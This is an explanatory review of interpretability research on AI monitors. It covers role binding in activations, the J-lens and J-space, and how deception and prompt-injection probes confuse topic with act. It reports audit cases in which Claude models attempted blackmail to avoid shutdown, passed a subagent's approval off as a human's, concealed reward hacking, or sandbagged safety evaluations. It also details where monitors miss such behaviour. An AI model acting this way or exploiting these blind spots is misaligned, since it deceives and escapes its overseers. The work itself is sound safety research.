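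Causal evidence also comes from a test in which three language models read "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and had to supply the next word. The researchers used their fitted code to compute how the activations should change if "linguist" replaced "actor", and applied that change. The effects across layers and tokens were almost the same as those of ordinary activation patching, with correlations above 0.999. But the probes' training sentences all had the same word order, so the probes, like the fitted code, could have picked up position instead of role.

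Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, separated word order from roles. They started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with two variants:

- **Same roles, different grammar:** "The author was saved by the lawyer"
- **Swapped roles, same grammar:** "The author saved the lawyer"

If roles dominated a model's representation, the first variant would be closer to the original. In BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, similarity reflected the grammar rather than who saved whom. Human ratings of the same sentences did reflect the roles. The researchers found little evidence of role information in any subset of the models' hidden units, although some attention heads captured roles regardless of the grammar.

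The similarity result shows that a monitor using cosine similarity to compare plans with known bad ones could rate "the auditor deceived the model" as very close to "the model deceived the auditor", and miss a passive version of the bad plan. The result is weaker evidence about trained probes, because they could detect a small but consistent difference that has almost no effect on overall similarity.

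The weak result for hidden units is harder to reconcile with the success of linear probes at telling agent from patient in the residual stream. Dawlah and colleagues, who trained those probes, put the same entity in each role and in each position, using active and passive sentences, relative clauses and other constructions, so the probes couldn't rely on word order alone. The two studies differ in their sentences and methods, and Denning and colleagues used fairly old models trained only to predict words. A linear probe can probably read roles from current models' activations, but roles probably account for only a small part of the activation.

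### Relations as linear maps

A relation can also take the form of an operation that turns one entity into another. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a simple formula can approximate how models recall facts:

o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the activation for the subject, such as "France", and o is the representation of the object, such as "Paris". The matrix W and vector b belong to the relation "has the capital" and stay the same for all countries. The formula worked well for some relations, but models also correctly predicted many facts that it couldn't recover. Where it works, it identifies the relation, which a binding ID doesn't. However, it needs a separate matrix for each relation, and it concerns facts learned in training rather than facts that appear only in the prompt, such as who approved a request this morning.

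*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compares this formula with a bilinear one, which scores a possible fact as

score = sᵀ·M·o

A bilinear score multiplies entries of the subject vector s by entries of the object vector o, weighted by a matrix M for the relation. Swapping s and o generally changes the score, so it can represent the direction of a relation. Transposing M gives the inverse relation, for example "child of" from "parent of". Many models that learn that A's parent is B can't infer that B's child is A. In a model without this problem, the accuracy of a bilinear probe rose sharply in layers 6 to 9. This fits the idea that models need a multiplicative code to use relations in both directions, but the evidence comes from models trained on facts about families.

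### The same fact in two formats

A probe's results for even a simple fact can depend on the position in the text. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits such as "honest" or "brave", and tried to read the traits from the activations at the full stops.

While the model reads about Bob, its activations contain both Bob's trait and that of Alice, whom the text described just before. The model encodes the two traits in different formats, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The probe weights for the two slots correlated at only 0.11. A probe limited to one format identified 29.7% of the traits of all characters described so far, compared with 47.0% for two formats and 56.3% for four.

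The model uses these slots for different purposes. In a shorter list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the researchers patched activations to change what the model had stored about Alice. Patching the current-entity slot, at Alice's own tokens, changed the answer to "Is anyone tall?" and to questions about the tall character's name. Patching the prior-entity slot, at Bob's tokens, had almost no effect on either, even though a probe can read Alice's trait there. The prior-entity slot did help the model answer "Who came after Alice?" and judge whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. So the model can use information in comparisons that it can't report when asked directly.

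Suppose a text describes a deceptive reviewer and then an honest agent. A deception probe trained on current-entity examples would probably respond during the reviewer's description but not the agent's. A probe trained on a mixture of current-entity and previous-entity examples might respond during both, and an observer could easily conclude that the agent is deceptive. Bogdan and Lindsey warn of a similar mistake with sparse autoencoders, because a feature's label comes from the nearby text but the feature may concern the previous entity.

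In conversations, the slots depend on who spoke last. The researchers found no fixed slot for "the user" or "the assistant", so a monitor can't learn what the model represents about the user by reading one direction.

They also tested sentences in which one word belongs to two bindings, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Asked what Bob prepares, Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing, and much larger open models often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, handled the difficult version most reliably, but nobody outside their developers can easily check how. Given "the reviewer wrote and the agent approved the release," a weaker model may itself fail to represent who did what, and then no monitor could recover the relation from its activations.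 A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem by restating the two facts separately.

### Swapping the reviewer and the agent

A toy calculation shows what these findings mean for a monitor. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first stands for "reviewer" and the second for "agent". The third is an order tag, which is 1 for the first participant in the sentence and −1 for the second.

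| Sentence | At the first participant | At the second participant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approved the agent's request | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| The agent approved the reviewer's request | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| The reviewer's request was approved by the agent | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

All three averages are the same, so a monitor that averages over tokens can't distinguish the sentences. The same thing happens with binding IDs. "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome" and "Alice lives in Rome, Bob lives in Paris" contain the same people, cities and IDs, so the sums are equal.

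Keeping the highest token score can help tell the sentences apart. A probe with weights (0, 1, 1) gives the two participants scores of 1 and 0 in the first sentence, and 2 and −1 in the second, so a threshold of 1.5 flags only the second. But the probe misses the third sentence, which means the same as the second but gets the same scores as the first, because the tag records the participants' order and not their roles.

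In a real model, the activation at "reviewer" is identical in the first and third sentences, since the model has processed only "The reviewer" in both cases. Whether the reviewer will approve something or ask for approval becomes clear only at later tokens. The full stop is a good place to look for these roles, since the probes for subject and object worked on vectors that cover the whole sentence. Averaging dilutes this later information but doesn't necessarily erase it.

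A monitor could also use the tags directly, but it would have to compare two tokens, because a tag at "request" identifies a participant only by matching that participant's tag. With two possible tags, "the tags match" is the opposite of an exclusive-or, so a weighted sum of the two activations can't compute it. The monitor needs some kind of multiplication, as in the propositional probes researchers have built for this purpose.

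Matching tags could show that the reviewer and the request belong together, but not whether the reviewer approved, rejected or wrote the request. The tags may also hint at the relation, since Bogdan and Lindsey note that earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt found partly different tags on "food" after "Alice prepares" and after "Alice consumes". Without such a hint, a monitor would have to get the relation from the verb and work out each participant's role.

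Developers who want a simpler monitor can train a probe at the end of each sentence on all of these variants, including passives and sentences in which the agent approves its own request while the reviewer is away. That last case is a useful test because it mentions the reviewer, agent, approval and request, just like the harmless sentence.

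## What does the Jacobian lens show of negation and roles?

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a list of words. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They proposed using it to monitor AI models but noted that a list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. Some of their experiments are relevant to negation, and in November 2026 Dawlah and colleagues tested the method on roles.

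### How the lens works

An activation in a middle layer influences what the model writes at that position and at every later one. If one of its numbers rises slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer activations, which determine the model's next words. The Jacobian is the grid of slopes describing this influence. The entry in row i and column j is how much number i of the final activation changes per unit change in number j of the middle activation.

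These slopes depend on the text, and a direction might make "approval" more likely in one text only because of some peculiarity of that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and over the positions within them, which leaves the general tendency to say a word. This gives one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

where t is the position of the middle activation and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's usual rescaling step and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U:

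word scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h)

Suppose activations have two numbers, and at the final layer the first stands for "approval" and the second for "deploy". If the middle layer stores them in the opposite order, J_ℓ swaps them back. For h = (1, 2), the J-lens computes J_ℓ·h = (2, 1) and ranks "approval" first. The logit lens skips J_ℓ and reads (1, 2) directly, so it would wrongly rank "deploy" first.

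Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is a weighted sum of the entries of h. The J-lens is therefore like a set of linear probes, one per vocabulary token, with weights that come from the model's slopes instead of from labelled examples.

The average is only an approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that J_ℓ would be the best linear predictor of the model's average future activation if activations followed a normal distribution. In Qwen3-8B, the errors were largest in the early layers, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise. A small share of position pairs, many of them close together, also dominated the average, so the readout favours words the model might output soon. The lens may also not suit small models. In *J-Lens*, a failed replication on GPT-2, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small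 and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

### J-space

To list the active concepts compactly, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the activation as closely as possible with a weighted sum of a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. J-space, which they also call the workspace, is the set of all such sums. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes what the lens is meant to detect as information that the model doesn't output but could if asked.

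J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, but it is important for reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the J-lens readout in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" part of the activations for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts.

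The J-lens directions together usually span the whole activation space, so the exact scores of all words would preserve nearly everything a linear probe could use. A monitor loses relations when it keeps only the few highest-scoring words.

Negation is also hard to detect because J-space doesn't allow negative weights. Suppose the vocabulary has two words whose directions are at right angles, and an activation equals 2 × "deploy" minus 1 × "approval". Its J-space component is 2 × "deploy", the same as for a plan that never involved approval. J-space therefore can't show that the model is suppressing a concept. The negation becomes visible only if the model activates another word for it, such as "unauthorised".

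### Audits and the case for monitoring

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to safety tests of several Claude models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the readout included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for words about tests and simulations. With these removed, the model described the situation as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, cautions that this intervention may partly work by stopping the model from writing words like "test", which would change the rest of its reasoning.

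A case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the reviewer example. Claude had a subagent (a second AI it directs) approve Claude's action, then presented the approval as a human's. The readout included "fake" and "fraud" while Claude composed the message, and "unsafe" when it acted. These words don't show who approved what, but they could distinguish a false approval from a real one. A single case can't establish that, because it doesn't show what the readout contains when a human has approved.

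The lens also detected hidden aims on ordinary prompts. One model had learned in training to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in the readout of a comparison model without the hidden aim.

Gurnee and colleagues propose the lens for monitoring because it takes little compute, needs no labelled examples and produces readable output. They suggest using it to flag transcripts for review, but don't consider it sufficient on its own. Many routine computations bypass J-space, so a well-practised harmful behaviour might too, and a plan whose key concept has no single-token name may not show up clearly. They also point out that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. They think it plausible that the model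 organises these concepts into relations and roles that the lens doesn't show.

The review likewise calls the lens useful but expects it to miss some concepts and raise false alarms. In a comment on the review, a reader describes testing the lens on a version of Qwen2.5 7B that silently follows hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, while a simple method based on word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so this test doesn't show that the lens beats reading the transcript.

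### Trying not to think of something

To see whether instructions change the readout, Gurnee and colleagues had models copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while a concept such as citrus fruits appeared elsewhere in the prompt. The copied text was always the same, so any sign of fruit in the readout had to come from the rest of the prompt. For concepts and small sums, the results were roughly as follows:

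| What the prompt does | How often the concept tops the readout at some point |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention it | Almost never |
| Calls it irrelevant to the task | Less often than after a mere mention |
| Mentions it without any instruction | In most trials |
| Forbids thinking about it | About as often as after a mere mention |
| Asks the model to concentrate on it | Slightly more often than after a mere mention |

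Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that a concept is less active when the model is told not to think about it than when the model is told to think about it. This holds for the "irrelevant" wording, but a direct prohibition makes little difference. A monitor that measures only the strength of "citrus" therefore can't reliably distinguish "think about citrus" from "do not think about citrus".

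Other words in the readout may help. In a second experiment, the researchers used 40 concepts, most of them famous names such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and compared a finished Claude model with its base version. They counted how often certain words reached the top five of the readout while the model copied the sentence:

| Word in the readout | Finished model, told not to think of the concept | Base model, told not to | Either model, told to think of it |
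|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | Nearly always | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| A word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| "damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |

The finished model's readout revealed the prohibition through the word "fail", not through the concept itself. A monitor that looked for "fail" would have caught 93% of the prohibitions without a false alarm. With only 40 concepts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 7%, and it would probably be much higher for a coding agent, whose tests often fail. The word also doesn't show what failed. If the readout is "deploy, approval, fail", the agent may have failed to get approval, to deploy, or to avoid thinking about either one.

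Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret "damn" as a sign that the model detects its own lapse, but say that the word may be a response to the instruction instead. Their data can hardly distinguish between these explanations, because the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, leaving almost no successful attempts for comparison.

### A model may need a concept in order to avoid it

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country the sentence describes or a country it does not describe. They used 63 items on which the model reliably did both.

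Removing the "France" direction in the early workspace layers, a little over a third of the way through the model, barely affected its ability to name France. But when the task was to avoid France, the model named it about five times as often as it did with the direction intact. Removing the direction for a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The model apparently uses its representation of France to avoid saying "France".

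The same could apply to rules. An agent told "do not deploy tonight" may need "deploy" to be active to comply, and a monitor that treats "deploy" as a sign of intent would then flag an obedient agent. Removing the concept to make the agent safer could even lead it to break the rule. In the late workspace layers, however, removing "France" made the model less likely to say it in both tasks, so a concept there is better evidence of what the model is about to say.

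### Readouts that do separate minimal pairs

The lens can distinguish two nearly identical texts if the model has already inferred what the difference means and there is a word for the result. In one example, a user says they took either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and adds that the pain is gone. At "is" in that remark, the finished model's readout contained "safe" for the normal dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The base model's readout contained words such as "pain" and "feels" for both.

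A second example shows that the readout does not just repeat words from the prompt. The researchers showed the model a series of earlier choices, told it that the last one had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat that choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the readout. Swapping the words for the two strategies reversed the model's choice.

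An agent's readout might similarly contain "unauthorised" when the agent plans to deploy without approval. But a model may use information without placing a word for it in J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue a passage set in the past, it used the correct tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When they asked it to say when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was reading the same passage. So an agent's readout may contain no word for a violation if nobody has asked the agent to check its plan against the rule.

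Developers could try to add a direction for the whole phrase "without approval". Gurnee and colleagues describe a variant called the template lens, which averages the activations just before a given word or phrase in many short passages and subtracts the average for other words. They built it for about 12,700 common words and could read "blackmail" as one concept, where the J-lens showed only "black". A direction for "without approval" would tie the negation to the right noun, but developers would have to think of each such phrase in advance, and the lens could still fail to distinguish planning to act without approval from being told not to.

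### Doctors and nurses

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether J-space contains roles, using three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last was further trained to follow instructions. Their 2,400 sentences used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in four constructions, with role and word order balanced against each other.

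One of their worked examples pairs the doctor with a lawyer. After each sentence, they asked the model who treated someone and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of "doctor" divided by that of "lawyer":

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | Agent | +8.37 |
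| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | Patient | −2.38 |

The sign is correct in all four cases, so the model's answers depend on role rather than word order. Over the full set, the three models named the right person 79%, 88% and 99% of the time.

The researchers then trained linear probes to identify a person's role from the activation at the end of the sentence, about three quarters of the way through each model. They split each activation into its J-space component, built from 16 words, and the remainder. As a control, they kept only the part of the activation that lies along 16 random directions. These are the accuracies when the probe had seen the same pair of people in training:

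| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder without J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models clearly represent the roles, and removing J-space barely reduces a probe's accuracy. A probe on J-space alone does little better than guessing, and slightly worse than a probe on random directions. That gap is under two percentage points in both Gemma models, so J-space is about as uninformative as the random directions. More complex probes, including one that multiplies pairs of entries as a tensor product code would require, gave similar results.

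The design favours this result because the question about who treated whom came after the sentence, so the activations contained no trace of it. In the experiment on past tense, a word for the property entered J-space only when the question came first. Researchers could test whether the same is true of roles by putting the question before the sentence. The existing order may be more realistic for a monitor, though, since agents seldom receive a question about who did what before they form a plan.

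### New pairs of people

The 98% accuracy also depends on testing with pairs used in training. When the researchers trained the end-of-sentence probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy fell to 28% for the full stream and 32% for J-space, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Some failure of this kind is to be expected even if the model binds roles perfectly. In Smolensky's code, with a and p for agent and patient, "the doctor treated the nurse" and its reverse differ by (a − p)⊗(doctor − nurse). A probe trained on doctors and nurses, and on teachers and students, therefore has roughly the weights

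w = (a − p)⊗(doctor − nurse + teacher − student)

The scores it gives to a sentence about a driver and a passenger and to the reversed sentence differ by

‖a − p‖² · (doctor − nurse + teacher − student)·(driver − passenger)

The first factor is positive. The second depends only on how similar the occupations are. If it is near zero, the probe performs at chance, and if it is negative, the probe gets the roles backwards. However, this account doesn't explain why Dawlah and colleagues report the same scores for all three models, whose vectors for the occupations must differ. They attribute the inversion to the probing set-up, and the identical scores support that explanation.

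They consider the tests at the person's own token more informative. Probes trained on other pairs were 59–64% accurate there with the full stream, 58–71% with random directions and 51–52% with J-space. The full-stream accuracy is low partly because the activation at that token can't yet reveal the role when the person comes first in the sentence. A probe can therefore only guess in half of the active and passive sentences, which limits its accuracy on them to 75%.

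Relative to that limit, the full stream contains a moderately general signal for roles and J-space contains almost none. The comparison is still imperfect because the random directions beat the full stream in Qwen, which suggests that the full-stream probes learned details of the training pairs. Developers who monitor a fixed set of participants, such as one agent and its reviewer, could avoid much of this problem by training the probes on those two.

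### Steering and ablation

Dawlah and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether the models use J-space to bind roles. They pushed the activation at one token along a direction meant to make a person more agent-like or more patient-like. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing one way changed the log-odds of naming that person as the agent by +0.94, and pushing the other way changed them by −0.99. A random push changed them by −0.01.

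The push apparently made the model more or less likely to output "doctor", whether the doctor was the agent or the patient. If it had changed the person's role, its effect should have depended on the person's original role, but that dependence was no larger than for a push along the direction of somebody absent from the sentence. In Qwen, the push had no clear effect on either the role or the likelihood of "doctor".

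This result is only weak evidence that J-space plays no part in binding. The researchers fitted the direction by finding the change to the activation that most favours one name over the other, averaging over sentences with both roles. We should expect a direction chosen this way to change the name. Their other method, which compared agents with patients directly, gave unstable directions at the end of the sentence.

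A check on the strength of the edits also failed. Swapping the J-lens components of two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", changed the probability of the other name by at most 0.0048, although Dawlah and colleagues had required 0.05. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps worked much better, but they edited every token across a range of layers, whereas Dawlah and colleagues edited one token at one layer.

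Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's token gave clearer results. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on the question about roles fell from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on a question about the people's professions stayed at 92%. Removing ten random directions had almost no effect on roles. The finding held for three versions of the lens, but not for removal at the end of the sentence. The removal hardly affected Qwen.

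The paper counts Gemma-3-12B as a second model without damage specific to binding, but the model's result is ambiguous. Its accuracy on roles fell from 88% to 74%, and the drop relative to the control question was nearly as large as in the bigger Gemma. However, accuracy on the control question also fell, and the two questions weren't equally easy to begin with, so the researchers' own rules excluded the comparison.

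J-space can matter for binding in the larger Gemma without containing the roles. It may hold the fact that this person is a doctor, while the rest of the activation holds the fact that they did the treating. Removing "doctor" would then leave the model with a role but no name to put in the answer. This explanation would fit the earlier evidence that models keep content and binding tags as separate parts of an activation, but nobody has tested it here. If it is right, a monitor that reads "doctor" and "lawyer" in J-space still can't tell who treated whom.

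Dawlah and colleagues mostly read each model at a single layer, though J-space did no better at the few other layers they tried in two of the models. Their conclusion about monitors is best supported for short sentences that a model reads. An agent that has just judged its own plan deceptive might have "deceive" and "secretly" in J-space when it is the deceiver and "victim" when it isn't, but these sentences can't test that.

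### The R-lens is not a relation reader

Dawlah and colleagues also used a newer method, the R-lens, on the larger Gemma. In their section on earlier work, they say that it sorts directions by relation and shows which relational structures exist. If that were true, its failure would be strong evidence that relations are missing.

*R-Lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026), the post that introduced the method, describes the R-lens differently, as a replacement for the J-lens that treats certain nonlinear steps as constant when it computes gradients, so that fewer errors build up on the way back from the final layer. It still produces a ranked list of words. The "R" comes from relevance propagation, the technique behind the change. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the documentation of the released files, confirms that the two lenses differ only in their gradients. Dawlah and colleagues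 describe the R-lens correctly in their introduction.

The R-lens helps in early layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it listed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did so only at layer 14. Removing R-lens directions also lowered accuracy more than removing J-lens directions in nearly all the models tested. But the R-lens still produces only a list of concepts, though a clearer one. Its results therefore show that the findings don't depend on one way of computing the slopes, but they aren't evidence about methods designed to read relations.

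### Taiwan and Iceland

A small pilot experiment from August 2026 applied the J-lens to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that gives politically compliant answers about China. It compared 95 sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is a sovereign country, with harmless ones of the same form, such as whether Iceland is, and measured how active certain words were when the answer didn't express them. For proper nouns, this signal separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97, so it looks like an excellent detector of concealment.

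But questions about China that had nothing to do with the model's guidelines produced 89% of the signal. When further training made the model give the compliant answer more consistently, the signal rose to 130% of its original level. The pilot had predicted a fall, on the assumption that the model would now believe its answers, but nobody checked whether it did. These results suggest that the lens responded mostly to Taiwan as a topic and much less to whether the model was concealing anything about it. The evidence is weak because the experiment covered one model, one topic and one random seed, and tracked only words chosen in advance.

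## Do deception and prompt-injection probes detect the act or the topic?

Deception is a relation between a speaker, a listener and a claim. A sentence can mention all three without deceiving anyone, as an apology for a lie does. Developers who use a deception probe need to know whether an alarm means the model is deceiving someone or only that the text mentions deception. The same question arises for probes that detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, file or web page for an AI agent to read.

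### How Apollo trained its probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, trained deception probes on activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two simple datasets. The first contains instruction pairs. Llama processes a statement of fact as its own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which instruction came before. The second contains role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) also use the instruction-pair method, with facts such as the size of the blue whale. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true.

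The tests were more realistic. In some, Llama concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The AUROC of 0.96–0.999 measures how well the probe separates deceptive from honest responses in such tests. The detection rate of 95–99% uses a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat. Ordinary chat seldom involves deception, so the 1% figure is weak evidence of how often the probe would flag an honest model talking about lying.

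Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the work, notes that the probe fired far less on ordinary chat and may therefore partly detect text related to deception. The probe trained on role-plays separated deceptive from honest responses well but couldn't separate deceptive responses from ordinary chat. A deception probe therefore has to pass both comparisons, since a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

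### Confessions, sarcasm and recitals

Apollo's probe also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. Suppose the tests of a software change have failed, and an agent writes one of these messages to its reviewer:

| Message | Who deceives the reviewer | When | Is the agent deceiving now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests passed." | The agent | Now | Yes |
| "I lied when I told you that all tests had passed." | The agent | Earlier | No |
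| "The contractor lied to you about the tests." | The contractor | Earlier | No |

"All tests passed" is the only message that should trigger an alarm, but it is also the only one that doesn't mention lying. The confession involves the same speaker, listener and claim as the lie. To classify the confession correctly, a monitor has to link the deception to the earlier message and detect that the current one corrects it. A score for "deception" can't represent either link. If developers used the alarms to penalise the model, they would penalise it for confessing.

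Apollo Research also found responses that were misclassified because token scores were averaged, even though the individual scores were reasonable. In other cases, the probe flagged an honest response as deceptive for no obvious reason.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for more such errors with prompts that resemble deception but involve none:

- The model is sarcastic or plays a game in which it gives only wrong answers.
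- It speaks as a medieval peasant or an alien, who would hold false beliefs.
- It recites a deceptive line as an actor, or translates or paraphrases one.

Apollo's probes often had high false alarm rates on these prompts. An actor who says "I never touched the money" isn't asking anyone to believe it, so the probes miss whose claim it is and whether the listener should take it seriously. Every example in these tests is honest, so the tests measure only false alarms and don't show whether a real lie would have scored higher.

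### A probe for each kind of deception

One response is to train several narrower probes. Natarajan and colleagues first tested a probe with Apollo's default instructions on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, and its AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets. On one set of questions, whose prompts pressure the model to deny facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

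In one example from that set, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The default probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat an answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie and the model tells the truth. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the same answer as honest.

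They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each:

| Probe | Average AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The 0.797 overstates how well a real monitor would do, because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its results on the same data. Still, the choice reflects more than luck. When they split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. On new test data they generated for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default one for 12 of the 16 kinds, though it ranked among the top three for only eight.

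Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. They may have exploited quirks of each dataset, but the activations evidently contain something that separates honest responses from deceptive ones, and the default probe mostly misses it.

Natarajan and colleagues also compared 2,000 probes. The wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. The probes may instead detect which instruction the model was given, since they were trained to tell two instructions apart.

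### Misleading answers that contain no lie

Truth probes avoid the instruction problem but can miss true statements that mislead. Berger tested this with 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading answer that was not false. When asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, a model could mislead by replying that most African predators hunt animals such as antelope and zebras. After two examples, Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading answer for 74 questions, Llama 3.1 8B for 67 and Mistral 7B for only 22.

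Berger trained truth probes on about 6,200 statements. In one version each statement stood alone, and in the other it followed a question. The probes then flagged these shares of the answers:

| Model and training data | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, statements after a question | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
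| Gemma, statements after a question | 80% | 64% | 5% |

Training with questions helped, perhaps because an answer misleads only in relation to what the listener wanted to know. But many of the misleading answers fail to address the question, so the probes may have detected irrelevance. Berger included no irrelevant but harmless answers to test this. The models only read these answers during the probe test, so the results don't show what a probe would find in a model trying to mislead someone.

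### Prompt injections and the rest of the conversation

Whether text is a prompt injection depends on who wrote it, whom it addresses, and what it requests. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, count text as an injection if it asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. "Please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop" is also an instruction, but it isn't an injection because it is meant for a human reader.

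Kale and Vishwanath tested probes on six open models working as agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In the usual training data, a moment is positive if the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are the other moments of the same attacked runs. But injections arrive at predictable points in these runs and make documents longer. Kale and Vishwanath therefore trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the length of the texts. This classifier had no access to the model or the words, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98, close to the probes' 0.97–1.00.

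To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers changed only the text that the agent had just read. They also trained a new probe with two kinds of extra negatives from the same moments, namely the document without the injection and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. These are the median shares that each probe flagged at its default threshold, in applications it knew from training:

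| What the agent has just read | Usual probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| The document without the injection | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human | 90% | 33% |
| An attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% |

The usual probe detects some of the injection, since it distinguished attacks from the same moments without them at a median AUROC of 0.87. But it also responds strongly to the moment and to anything that looks like an instruction. The new probe raised that AUROC to 0.98. It also learned something about whom an instruction addresses, or at least about how style varies with the addressee, since its training data contained no harmless instructions to humans.

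In unfamiliar applications, the new probe still raised few false alarms, but it caught only 58% of the attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the usual probe. A stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal documents, also removes much of the difference between the probes, because neither then flags most of the documents without an injection. Even the new probe is limited, because its labels record whether the agent has read an injection, not whether the agent obeys it.

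The shortcut can be even cruder for agents that look at screenshots. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to detect malicious banners on web pages. It separated them from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. They then kept the same page, position, font and colour and changed only what the banner contained:

| Replacement for the malicious banner | AUROC of the malicious banner against it |
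|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.489 |
| A harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| A coloured rectangle without text | 0.990 |

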